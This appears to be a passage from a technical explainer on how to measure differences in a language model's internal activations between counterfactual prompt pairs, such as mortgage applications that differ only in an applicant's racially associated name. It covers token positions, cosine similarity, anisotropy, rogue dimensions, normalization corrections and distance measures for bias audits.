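# Measuring internal divergence between counterfactual prompts in language models

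## What is compared when two prompts differ in one detail

A counterfactual pair is two prompts that are the same except for one attribute under study, such as the race that an applicant's name suggests. Researchers and auditors look for bias by giving a language model both prompts and checking whether its answers differ. Anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers set by training) can also compare what the model computes before it answers. Internal divergence is any measured difference in that computation, either in the model's activations, which are the vectors of numbers it produces while processing a prompt, or in the reasoning it writes out before answering. Auditors care about internal divergence because a model could process the two prompts differently and still give the same answer. But there are many ways to measure it, and they can give very different impressions of the same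 prompts.

### A mortgage application with two names

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) compares a model's responses to pairs of mortgage applications that are identical except for the applicant's name, such as Emily in one and Lakisha in the other. Each prompt tells the model that it is an expert mortgage underwriter, lists the applicant's name, credit score, income, requested loan, loan-to-value ratio and county, and asks for a single letter, A to approve or B to deny. The study built 1,500 pairs from 15 White-associated and 15 Black-associated names and tested them on Gemma-3-12B-IT, a mid-sized Google model with downloadable weights. Judged by outputs alone, the model treated the two groups of names almost equally. It approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Its decision changed in only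 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the White-associated name and 10 in favour of the Black-associated name.

The design is older than language models. Economists used to audit employers by sending matched pairs of people, one White and one Black or Hispanic, to apply for the same jobs. Critics objected that coaching could not make two people alike in everything but race, and that the applicants knew the study's purpose. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) instead sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They assigned the names at random, so the same résumé could go out under either a White-sounding or an African-American-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American-sounding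 names.

Each employer in that study received up to four different résumés, so the effect of the name can be measured only as an average across employers. A language model keeps no memory from one prompt to the next unless someone builds that in, so an auditor can submit the same application twice, changing only the name, and compare the results for each pair.

A name suggests race without stating it, and this weakness carries over to language models. Bertrand and Mullainathan picked their names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names like Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively African-American by frequency but which many people did not perceive that way. A model may not associate names with race as those people did. Different cues for the same group may also have different effects. *Do Large Language Models Show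 Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a result by Tonneau and colleagues, from 14.8 million prompts, that such cues change a model's responses in only partly overlapping ways.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) uses the language of causal inference to describe every edit to a prompt as a compound treatment, meaning that it changes several things at once. For example, replacing "Emily" with "Lakisha" changes the name's racial association, but also its spelling, its frequency in the training data and, quite possibly, the number of tokens it is split into.

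### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Those pieces are tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 48 of them in Gemma-3-12B-IT. At every token position there is a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

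*h*(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here *h*(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (a small neural network inside the layer) transforms the vector at each position separately. An activation here means the vector at one layer and one position, which has 3,840 numbers in Gemma-3-12B-IT.

Attention in these models runs in one direction. As *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out, it draws on the current position and all the preceding ones, never on later ones. For a counterfactual pair this has two handy consequences. Every position before the name holds the same activations in both prompts, at every layer, since nothing there has any access to the name. And at the final position both prompts begin with the same token, so the starting vectors cancel and the difference between the two activations is a plain sum:

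Δ*h*(ℓ) = Σ [Δattention(*k*) + ΔMLP(*k*)], for *k* from 1 to ℓ

Everything in that sum originated at the name and reached the final position through attention. The sum can also get longer with depth simply because more layers have added to it. Tripathy and Buckmann averaged the difference at the final token over all their pairs and found that its length rose from near 0 at the first layer to about 1,200 at the next-to-last, then dropped to about 8 at the last. The rise alone does not show that race matters more to the model in later layers.

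### Which position to read

A prompt of a hundred tokens has a hundred activations per layer, so researchers have to choose which to compare. Tripathy and Buckmann use those at the final token, because the model produces its letter there and attention can by then have drawn on everything earlier in the prompt. The obvious alternative is to compare the activations at the name.

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, compared the last token of the name with the final token of the prompt, using college admissions prompts and a small Gemma model. At each position, they searched for the part of the activation that carries race, transplanted it from one prompt into another, and counted how often the model's decision matched the one it would have given had the name itself changed. The match rate reached 66%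 at the last token of the name and 85% at the final token of the prompt. They suspect the name position did worse partly because names and universities vary in token length, so the same position can hold part of a name in one prompt and something else in the other.

Changing a name in a prompt can also change the number of tokens. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) point out that Emily can be a single token where Emilee is two. They checked 7,469 fairly common first names in 12 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Of the White-associated names, 47.2% were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of the Black-associated names. Replacing a White-associated name with a Black-associated one will therefore often replace one token with two.

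The number of tokens in a name may itself affect the result. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, found that older models treated one-token and multi-token names differently even when race and gender were held fixed, and that race still mattered among one-token names. Nayeem and Rafiei paired names within the same racial and gender group, matched on frequency and length, and measured at an intermediate layer how readily favourable adjectives came up in a lending prompt. One-token names scored slightly higher on average across three models, though one of the three showed the opposite. They do not claim that tokenization is the cause, since names that get their own token may also differ in how they appeared in the training data. Whatever the cause, an auditor cannot attribute a difference between two names from the same group to a difference between groups.

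An extra token in the name also shifts every later token by one position, so the word at position 40 in Emily's prompt is at position 41 in Emilee's. Code that subtracts activations at matching positions then compares two different words. Aligning the prompts by word, or counting positions from the end, fixes this. Comparing only the final tokens also avoids the misalignment, but the opening instructions are still one token further away in Emilee's prompt.

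A third option is to pool all positions into one vector. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes the usual versions, which are mean pooling (averaging the activations over all tokens) and max pooling (keeping the largest value of each coordinate). For counterfactual pairs, a longer preamble shrinks the mean-pooled score even if the differences at later positions stay the same. This happens because tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so those before the name contribute exactly zero difference but still count in the average.

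Tests on other tasks have not settled which of these options is best. In the same work, the last token did best at detecting environmental themes in text, while max pooling did best for social and governance themes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found max pooling worse than the last token in every comparison it reports, and mean pooling not significantly better, but it had fitted its directions at the last token. A 2025 survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, describes the choice of which positions to read as "unclear."

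Even "the end of the prompt" is too vague, because chat models wrap each prompt in a few formatting tokens. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) compared four of these tokens at the end of the prompt in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. They steered the model by extracting a concept's vector from one token and adding it to the model's activations, then checked whether the output changed to match the concept. For a set of fears, steering worked about 75% of the time with the best of the four tokens and about 9% with the worst. For moods, it worked about 73% of the time with the token that was best for fears and 99% with another. For the mortgage prompt, the token from which the model produces its A or B is the sensible default, but researchers should name the exact token and ideally also report the result for a second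 one.

### Vectors, matrices and written reasoning

At a fixed position, one mortgage pair gives two vectors at each layer, one from the Emily prompt and one from the Lakisha prompt. The simplest measures reduce the two vectors to a single number, such as the distance or the angle between them.

With many pairs, the activations can be stacked into two matrices. The 1,500 activations for the White-associated names are the rows of one, and those for the Black-associated names, in the same order, are the rows of the other, so each matrix has 1,500 rows and 3,840 columns. Comparing the matrices can show, for example, whether all the applications shift the same way, or whether applications that sit close together under one set of names still do so under the other. A single pair can't show either. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures the second. Because it compares arrangements and ignores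 coordinates, it also works between models whose vectors differ in length. Nayeem and Rafiei used it to compare how 17 models arrange the same 7,460 first names, and found an average score of 0.694 within a model family and 0.544 between families.

The last thing an auditor can compare is the reasoning trace, the text a model writes if it is allowed to reason before it answers. Tripathy and Buckmann did not allow this and forced the model to answer with a single letter. Traces are easier to read than vectors but harder to compare, because they differ in length and the model usually samples its words at random, so even two traces from the same prompt will differ. Activations on a fixed prompt are the same every time, apart from rounding.

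### Four meanings of "divergence"

Suppose an auditor reports that the model's internals diverge by race. This could mean that the attribute is readable, so that a probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, can tell which group the name came from. That is to be expected, since the name is in the prompt. Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe does not show whether any later layer uses the information the probe detects.

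The auditor might instead mean that the name swap changes the activations more than other edits of its size do. Every edit changes them somewhat, so a nonzero difference is not evidence that race has a special effect. Yang and colleagues therefore compare the edit under study with a benign edit, such as a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens.

The movement may also have a consistent direction. If 1,500 difference vectors of equal length pointed in unrelated directions, they would mostly cancel, and their average would be about 1/39 as long as each of them (one over the square root of 1,500). A much longer average therefore suggests a common shift. The mortgage data require some care because the 1,500 pairs use only 15 names per side. Effects specific to individual names repeat across pairs, so averaging shrinks them only to about a quarter of their size.

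The claim may also be that the divergence affects the decision. The model approves when its score for A exceeds its score for B, so a large shift in activations can leave the same score higher, and a small shift can change which is higher if the two were close. The gap between the scores is worth recording along with the letter, since it can change when the letter doesn't. In the mortgage experiment, neither the gap nor the letter differed significantly by race.

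A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. Much of the confusion in this area comes from testing one question and reporting the result as an answer to another.

### What makes a measure valid

Interpreting a divergence score requires a baseline, which is the score to expect if the claim were false. Two identical prompts have a distance of 0 and a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the vectors) of 1, but few claims are about identical prompts. If the claim concerns race, the baseline is the score for a swap between two names of the same group. For reasoning traces, the baseline has to allow for how much two runs on the same prompt differ. The score for unrelated texts also needs checking, because their activations can point in similar directions (anisotropy), in which case a cosine near 1 is weak evidence that two prompts are represented similarly.

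A measure of divergence also needs a meaningful scale. For the same activations, Tripathy and Buckmann report a cosine similarity close to 1 at nearly all layers, which looks like no divergence, and an average difference of length 1,200, which looks enormous. That average difference is roughly 1% of the size of a typical activation at the layers they checked. The percentage is easier to interpret than either of the other figures, but it does not establish whether a 1% difference is enough to matter.

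Finally, the measure has to be sensitive to the difference the claim is about. CKA subtracts each matrix's average before comparing them, so it would stay at 1 if every application with a Black-associated name shifted by the same vector. An auditor of bias would want to detect that uniform shift.

One can test sensitivity in advance. Yang and colleagues swapped the gender terms in medical vignettes and asked two models, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases, as it should. They then raised the patient's age by one year instead and asked the same question. Four of their five metrics showed no significant effect beyond that of a paraphrase, and the fifth only just crossed the threshold. A similar test is easy to build for mortgage prompts. Changing an excellent credit score to a terrible one should have a strong effect, while any measure of race should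 respond only weakly when one White-associated name replaces another.

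## Cosine similarity and why unrelated activations look alike

The usual way to compare two activations *a* and *b* is by their cosine similarity,

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Here *a* · *b* is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) and ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Lengthening or shortening either vector doesn't change the score, which is convenient for activations because their lengths vary a lot from layer to layer.

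A cosine of 0.99 between two texts' activations can come entirely from a component that is the same for every text, so it doesn't show that the model represents the two texts almost identically. Suppose every activation at some layer is the sum of a shared component of length 10 and a component of length 1 that depends on the text. Take two unrelated texts whose own components are at right angles to each other and to the shared one. Only the shared component contributes to the dot product, which is 10 × 10 = 100. Each activation has length √(10² + 1²) = √101, so the cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. Without the shared component, it would be 0.

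### Anisotropy and the random-pair baseline

Activations of unrelated words can have high cosine similarity in real models. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, drew random words from different sentences, ran the sentences through three early language models (ELMo, BERT and GPT-2), and averaged the cosine between the words' activations. The average would be 0 if activations were spread evenly over all directions, but it was well above 0 in almost every layer. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rose to nearly 1 in the last layer.

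The standard measure of this anisotropy is the expected cosine of a random pair:

μ(ℓ) = average of cos(*h*(ℓ, *x*), *h*(ℓ, *y*)) over unrelated *x* and *y*

where *h*(ℓ, *x*) is the activation for *x* at layer ℓ. The same number is the random-pair baseline for any other cosine at that layer. Ethayarajh gives the example of a word whose activations in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If random words average 0, the model treats the word almost the same way everywhere. If random words average 0.99, two uses of the word are less alike than two words picked at random.

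*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) uses the mean-norm ratio alongside the random-pair cosine. This ratio is the length of the average activation divided by the average length of the activations. In the worked example, the text-specific components cancel out over many texts, so the average activation has length 10 and the ratio is 10/√101, about 0.995. Squaring it gives 0.99, the random-pair cosine. This relationship holds whenever the activations have equal lengths, because the average of all pairwise dot products is the dot product of the average vector with itself. It also holds approximately in real models such as the code model CodeLlama, where the ratio runs from 0.85 to 0.99 across layers. Those values square to 0.72 and 0.98, and the measured random-pair cosine runs from 0.74 to 0.97.

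### Rogue dimensions

The dot product is a sum over coordinates, so the cosine is too. Coordinate *i* contributes

*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

and averaging this over random pairs shows which coordinates produce the anisotropy. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In GPT-2's final layer, three of the 768 dimensions produced 97% of the random-pair cosine. In the next-to-last layer of XLNet, another model of that period, a single dimension produced 99.6% of it. At the final layer that dimension had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Timkey and van Schijndel call such dimensions "rogue."

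A dimension with a huge but nearly constant value raises every cosine by about the same amount, so it barely affects which pairs rank as most similar. A dimension with a huge variance is worse, because it also determines the ranking. To check for this, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top dimensions and recomputed the cosines. In XLNet's final layer, the cosines computed without the top dimension explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original ones. In GPT-2's final layer, the figure was 82% after deleting one dimension and 23% after deleting three.

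They then set individual dimensions to zero and measured how much the model's word predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominate cosine had very little effect on the predictions, though the mismatch was milder in BERT. These rogue dimensions often responded to trivial properties, such as whether the token was a full stop or came first in the text. So cosine can stay near 1 despite a difference that affects the output, or drop because of a change that has little effect on it.

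### Why the shared component exists

Researchers initially attributed anisotropy to rare tokens. Training repeatedly lowers the probability of tokens that seldom occur, and they thought this moved all the representations in a common direction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this explanation on models that read characters or bytes, which have no rare word fragments to push away. Those models were clearly anisotropic, and the ones that worked purely with characters or bytes seemed to be more so. All the speech transformers they tested and most of the vision transformers were also anisotropic, but most of the convolutional vision networks, which don't rely on attention, were not.

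Godey and colleagues argue that attention itself causes this similarity. Attention scores are dot products between "query" and "key" vectors, and a model needs some large scores to focus on a few tokens. Across checkpoints from a BERT model's training, the average query and the average key drifted along a common line, in the same or opposite directions, while attention became more sharply focused. Even an untrained transformer block made its inputs slightly more similar. The evidence about training comes from a single model, though, because the researchers could not find checkpoints for speech or vision models.

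More recent work again attributes anisotropy partly to training and word frequency. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, found that training updates concentrate unusually strongly along a few directions that the activations already occupy. They also review reasons to think that anisotropy is partly useful. For instance, packing information into few dimensions may help a model generalize. An auditor can measure the baseline and correct for it even though the cause is still unsettled.

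### Random-pair cosines in current models

GPT-2, BERT and XLNet date from 2018 and 2019, but newer models have the same problem. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports average cosines of 0.79 to 0.98 between unrelated questions in ten models, with all five Qwen models above 0.91. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports 0.86 to 0.99 across 21 models, at the layers where each model's languages overlap most.

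These values depend heavily on which vector one reads. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examines Mamba, a model that carries a running memory through the text instead of using attention. For ten sentences on unrelated topics, such as cats and quantum mechanics, the final memory states had an average cosine of 0.9999. The same model's outputs, averaged over tokens, had an average cosine of 0.453. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports values between 0.41 and 0.75 for last-token vectors from several language models.

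| Model | Vector compared | Random-pair cosine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Average over question tokens | 0.98 | Park and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Average over question tokens | 0.93 | Park and colleagues |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Average over question tokens | 0.87 | Park and colleagues |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | Average over question tokens | 0.79 | Park and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Average over code tokens | 0.84–0.95, by layer | Diera and colleagues |
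| Qwen2.5-7B | Last token | 0.57 | Parupudi |
| Mistral-7B | Last token | 0.47 | Parupudi |

The last-token values are lower, plausibly because averaging over tokens cancels some of what varies from token to token and keeps what they all share. But the models and texts also differ, so the table can't establish that averaging is the cause. Researchers therefore need to measure their own baseline, at the same layer and position and with the same prompt format, instead of relying on a published one. They also need to match text length. In Qwen2.5-Coder, Diera and colleagues found that the cosine between programs and English problem descriptions tracked the average program length in each language, with a rank correlation as strong as 0.96 at some layers.

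Two models can also have the same random-pair cosine for different reasons. Holmström and colleagues measured 0.99 for both Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta. However, covering 98% of the variance took 2 principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) for Qwen3-8B and 3,477 for OPT-6.7B. OPT's activations share a large offset but vary in thousands of directions around it, whereas Qwen's variation is almost all in a plane. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) points out that shifting every activation by the same vector changes the average cosine but not how evenly the activations use the available dimensions. It therefore also reports IsoScore, which measures this evenness and isn't affected by such a shift. Holmström and colleagues recommend publishing the random-pair cosine and the number of components next to any similarity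 score.

They also found that the dominant directions can miss an important attribute. In Qwen3-8B layers where two components held nearly all the variance, a probe using only those components could not identify a text's language, while a probe using all the others was correct 96–99% of the time. If race were stored in the same way, a cosine dominated by the top two directions would hardly reflect it.

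Anisotropic models can still perform well. Qwen3 and SmolLM3, the two most anisotropic families by these measures, were also the best at applying what they had learned in English to other languages.

### Corrections and their costs

The simplest correction is to subtract the mean. One averages the activations of many prompts at a given layer and position, calls the result *m*, and replaces each activation *h* with

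*h*′ = *h* − *m*

In the worked example, *m* is the shared component, so centering reduces the cosine between unrelated texts from 0.99 to 0. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports the same effect in Pythia-160m, a small research model, where centering reduced the average cosine between the centres of activation clusters from 0.362 to 0.002.

The result depends on which prompts are averaged to get *m*. In a bias audit, both prompts of a pair need the same *m*, because subtracting a separate mean for each group of names, as CKA does, would erase any uniform shift between the groups. Subtracting the mean also doesn't change how much each dimension varies. Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to three dimensions still controlled the cosine afterwards in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

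Standardizing deals with that by also dividing each dimension by its standard deviation *s*ᵢ:

*z*ᵢ = (*h*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ) / *s*ᵢ

After standardizing, every dimension has the same variance, so no single one can dominate. But standardizing also scales up dimensions that hardly vary, including any whose small variation is just noise. And because it works on one dimension at a time, it can leave a dominant direction in place if that direction is spread over many dimensions.

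Removing the top directions targets such cases. After subtracting the mean, one finds the first *D* principal components *u*₁, …, *u*_D and subtracts the part of each activation that lies along them:

*h*″ = *h*′ − Σ (*u*ₖ · *h*′) *u*ₖ, for *k* from 1 to *D*

Mu and Viswanath, who proposed this for word vectors in 2018 under the name "all-but-the-top," suggested setting *D* to about a hundredth of the number of dimensions, which would be 38 for Gemma-3-12B-IT, the model in the mortgage experiment. The results can be sensitive to this choice. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven components from RoBERTa, its final layer matched human judgments poorly, but it matched them better when they removed one.

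The larger risk is that the deleted directions carry the difference under study. If an auditor computes the components from prompts that differ mainly in the applicant's name, the direction that separates the names could be among the first removed. Computing the components from unrelated prompts makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

A fourth correction leaves the activations alone and rescales the score. Ethayarajh simply subtracted the baseline μ from the cosine. Park and colleagues also divide by the room left above it:

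(cos − μ) / (1 − μ)

An average unrelated pair now scores 0 and an identical pair scores 1, in every model and layer. In the worked example, unrelated texts again score 0. The formula doesn't change the order of pairs within a layer, so it can't correct a ranking that rogue dimensions have distorted.

Rescaling also magnifies small differences when μ is near 1. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 1 − μ is 0.0209, so rescaling multiplies every difference in cosine, including any error in estimating μ, by about 48. A raw cosine of 0.99 becomes 0.52 in that model and 0.95 in Aya-Expanse-8B, where μ is 0.79. Park and colleagues went back to raw cosines for their layer-by-layer plots because the rescaled ones could exaggerate differences in the lower layers.

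The choice of random pairs also matters. Park and colleagues computed μ from unrelated English questions, then compared mixed-language questions with their English and foreign-language versions. When the foreign language was Toba Batak, spoken in Indonesia, and the mixed question had English grammar, its rescaled similarity to the English version exceeded its rescaled similarity to the Toba Batak version by 4.4 on average. Rescaled similarity cannot exceed 1, so the similarity to the Toba Batak version must have averaged −3.4 or lower. By this measure, a question and its translation were far less alike than two unrelated English questions. The score no longer measured similarity relative to chance, because the chance level came from a different kind of text.

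The last option is to replace cosine with a measure that a few huge coordinates can't dominate. A rank-based measure replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector (largest, second largest and so on) and correlates the two lists of ranks, so a value of 180 counts only as the largest. An L1 measure adds up absolute differences, Σ|*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|, rather than the squared differences used in ordinary distance, so a large coordinate counts for less. Neither measure needs a reference set of prompts.

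But ranks discard size, so they stay the same when a change is too small to reorder the coordinates, and they may stay the same even when the top coordinate changes a lot. Ranks and L1 distances also depend on the choice of axes. Rotating all the activations together changes both but leaves every cosine the same, which is awkward if the model stores an attribute along a direction that mixes many coordinates.

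### When the corrections help

Timkey and van Schijndel compared four of these approaches by how well the corrected similarities between words matched human ratings. Standardizing worked best, improving the match consistently except in BERT's early layers. Using ranks helped in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardizing. Subtracting the mean helped in most models but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have exceptionally high variance.

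Parupudi's newer and much broader test covers 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders (models that turn text into vectors), using seven datasets of sentence pairs labelled for similarity, paraphrase or logical entailment. Each measure's score is its rank correlation with the labels. Parupudi calls an encoder "crowded" if a single coordinate holds more than 1% of the total variance. On average, the best alternative beat cosine by 0.055 on the nine crowded encoders and by a negligible 0.001 on the ten other encoders. On the crowded encoders, the rank-based measure alone gained 0.053 over cosine, and plain L1 distance gained 0.028.

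Auditors will mostly deal with crowded models. Eight of the nine plain language models in the test were crowded, while nearly all the well-spread encoders had been trained specifically to produce comparable vectors. Even with the gain, cosine's correlation with the labels averaged only 0.32 on the crowded encoders, compared with 0.60 on the well-spread ones.

The random-pair cosine was a mediocre predictor of whether cosine needs replacing. Its linear correlation with the gain from switching measures was 0.69, compared with 0.95 for the share of variance in the top coordinate (the gap was smaller for rank correlations). The encoder multilingual-E5-large has a random-pair cosine of 0.71, but its variance is well spread and cosine works fine. Qwen2.5-7B has a lower random-pair cosine, 0.57, but 15% of its variance is in one coordinate, and switching to the best alternative gained 0.067. These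 results fit what Timkey and van Schijndel found about constant and variable dimensions, since a shared offset raises every score while concentrated variance changes their order.

Parupudi then removed the top ten principal directions. On the crowded encoders, cosine's correlation with the labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42, and the advantage of the alternatives shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank the advantage by only 10%, so the improvement came from removing those particular directions. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten lowered cosine's score by 0.014 because the leading directions carried useful information.

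For an audit, this suggests looking at both diagnostics before choosing a correction. If the random-pair cosine is high but the variance is spread well across coordinates, subtracting the mean or rescaling is probably enough. If a few coordinates hold much of the variance, standardizing or using a rank-based measure is safer, ideally with a check that the conclusion holds under both.

These tests mostly involve sorting pairs of quite different sentences. One of Parupudi's datasets, PAWS, is closer to counterfactual pairs because its sentences are made by scrambling words, so two of them can share nearly all their words and still differ in meaning. On PAWS, cosine's correlation with the correct labels was just 0.14 for the crowded encoders and 0.24 for the well-spread ones. The best alternative measure raised the correlation by 0.03 for the crowded encoders and did not improve it for the well-spread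 ones.

### Why counterfactual pairs stay near 1

The weak results on PAWS point to a second source of inflation, which none of the corrections removes. The two prompts of a counterfactual pair look alike partly because of what the model adds to every activation, as unrelated texts do, but also because they are almost the same text.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from SONAR, a model that turns sentences into vectors. It compares a long sentence saying that funding "may be available" for a grants programme with a version saying that funding "may very well be available." The cosine between the two is 0.96. When one of the sentences is negated, the cosine is 0.98. Reversing the meaning moved the vectors apart less than adding emphasis did, and both changes were small compared with what the sentences had in common.

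The same thing can happen inside a model. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines 6,254 pairs of words that share their first token, and compares what attention contributes at the second token in an early layer. In three attention heads (separate units within the attention step), the cosine similarity was between 0.83 and 1.00 within these pairs, but between 0.14 and 0.23 for words with different first tokens, so the high similarity came from the shared token.

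Extending the worked example to a mortgage application shows why the corrections don't help. Suppose each activation has three perpendicular components: one of length 10 that all texts share, one of length 1 for the details of the application, and one of length 0.1 for the applicant's name. The Emily and Lakisha prompts share the first two and differ in the third. Their raw cosine is 101/101.01, or 0.9999. Subtracting the mean removes the component of length 10 and leaves 1/1.01, or 0.990. Rescaling also gives 0.990, since the baseline here is 100/101.01. Both corrections give two unrelated applications a score of 0, but the Emily and Lakisha prompts still score 0.99 because they describe the same application.

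The remaining 0.01 is hard to interpret. If replacing Emily with Anne also changes a component of length 0.1, that pair scores 0.990 too, with the same random-pair baseline. An auditor therefore can't tell from the baseline whether the difference has anything to do with race. To find out, the auditor needs a paraphrase like those of Yang and colleagues, or a placebo swap.

Cosine is also a poor scale for small differences, because it squares them. If two activations have the same length and the distance between them is a fraction δ of that length, then

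cos = 1 − δ²/2

A 10% difference gives a cosine of 0.995, and a 1% difference gives 0.99995. Tripathy and Buckmann averaged uncorrected cosines over their mortgage pairs, so we would expect values close to 1 at nearly all layers whether or not the model treated the names differently.

Differences this small can be lost to rounding. Tripathy and Buckmann ran the model in bfloat16, a compact number format in which the largest value below 1 is about 0.996. Code that also computed the cosine in that format would round 0.999 to 1. Converting the activations to a more precise format before comparing them avoids this.

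Cosine similarity also depends on the token position. At the final token, it is exactly 1 before the first layer and can only fall from there. At the edited tokens, it often rises instead. *TokDrift* (2025) makes small changes to the naming and spacing of computer code and finds that the cosine at the last changed token starts near 0 at the input layer and rises with depth. For the same pair of prompts in the same model, an auditor could therefore report convergence at the edited tokens or divergence at the final token.

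Using the pair's own average as *m* removes everything the two prompts share, but it also makes the cosine −1 for every pair, however large or small the difference was. The subtraction leaves (*a* − *b*)/2 for one prompt and (*b* − *a*)/2 for the other, which are exact opposites. All the information about the edit is in the vector *a* − *b*, so it is better to measure that vector directly.

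## Distances, difference vectors and classifiers

Subtracting one activation of a counterfactual pair from the other gives the pair's difference vector, *d* = *a* − *b*. The length of that vector is the Euclidean distance between the two activations:

‖*a* − *b*‖ = √(Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)²)

Subtracting one activation vector from the other cancels whatever they share, so the distance between them stays the same if the auditor first subtracts a common mean from both. This avoids the main problem with cosine similarity. But distance has no natural scale. A distance of 50 is large at a layer where activations have length 100 and tiny at one where they have length 10,000, and one model can contain both kinds of layer.

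### Why distance grows with depth

Each layer adds an output *u* to the residual stream *h*. The squared length then becomes

‖*h* + *u*‖² = ‖*h*‖² + 2(*h* · *u*) + ‖*u*‖²

The stream gets longer even if *u* is at right angles to *h*, which makes the middle term 0. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works out a simple case where *L* independent outputs of length 1 add up to a vector of length about √*L*. The stream gets shorter only if an output points against it strongly enough. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that outputs tend to point along the stream instead, because each layer computes its output from the stream.

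Growth in real models can be much faster than √*L*. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41 of GPT2-XL, which compounds to almost a factor of five. Their favoured explanation, which they call a guess, is that a layer can't easily erase what is already in the stream, because it receives only a rescaled copy, but it can outweigh it by adding something larger. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the average length rose from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31 of a Llama model. (It labels the model LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has only 16 layers, so the label is presumably a mistake.) However, Heimersheim and Turner also found that the length fell in parts of some EleutherAI models, and that the first token follows a different pattern.

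In that Llama model, a difference that stayed at 1% of the activations' length would grow about a hundredfold in raw distance, although no layer had amplified it relative to anything else. The usual remedy is the relative distance, which divides by the average length of the two activations:

δ = ‖*a* − *b*‖ / [(‖*a*‖ + ‖*b*‖) / 2]

An invented example with two-dimensional activations shows how far the measures can disagree:

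| Layer | *a* | *b* | Distance | Relative distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (10, 0) | (10, 1) | 1 | 0.100 | 0.995 |
| Middle | (100, 0) | (100, 5) | 5 | 0.050 | 0.999 |
| Late | (1000, 0) | (1100, 0) | 100 | 0.095 | 1.000 |

Raw distance grows a hundredfold. Relative distance halves and then nearly returns to its starting value, while by cosine the two prompts converge until they are identical. All the numbers are correct. Cosine shows no difference at the late layer because *b* points in the same direction as *a* and is only longer, and cosine does not measure length.

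Cosine is arguably the better guide there, because the next layer rescales its input to a standard length, which turns (1000, 0) and (1100, 0) into the same vector. The extra length still has some effect, since adding a later layer's output changes the direction of the longer stream slightly less. An auditor who reports both relative distance and cosine can tell a change of length from a change of direction.

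Relative distance is also affected by the shared component, which adds to the activation length in the denominator. In the earlier example, where activations had components of length 10 for all texts, 1 for the application and 0.1 for the name, the Emily and Lakisha prompts are 0.14 apart. That is 1.4% of the activations' length before subtracting the mean and 14% afterwards. The auditor can use either figure, as long as they state whether they subtracted the mean.

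### Averaging over many pairs

With *N* pairs, there are two ways to average, and they answer different questions:

average length = (1/*N*) Σ ‖*d*ᵢ‖

length of the average = ‖(1/*N*) Σ *d*ᵢ‖

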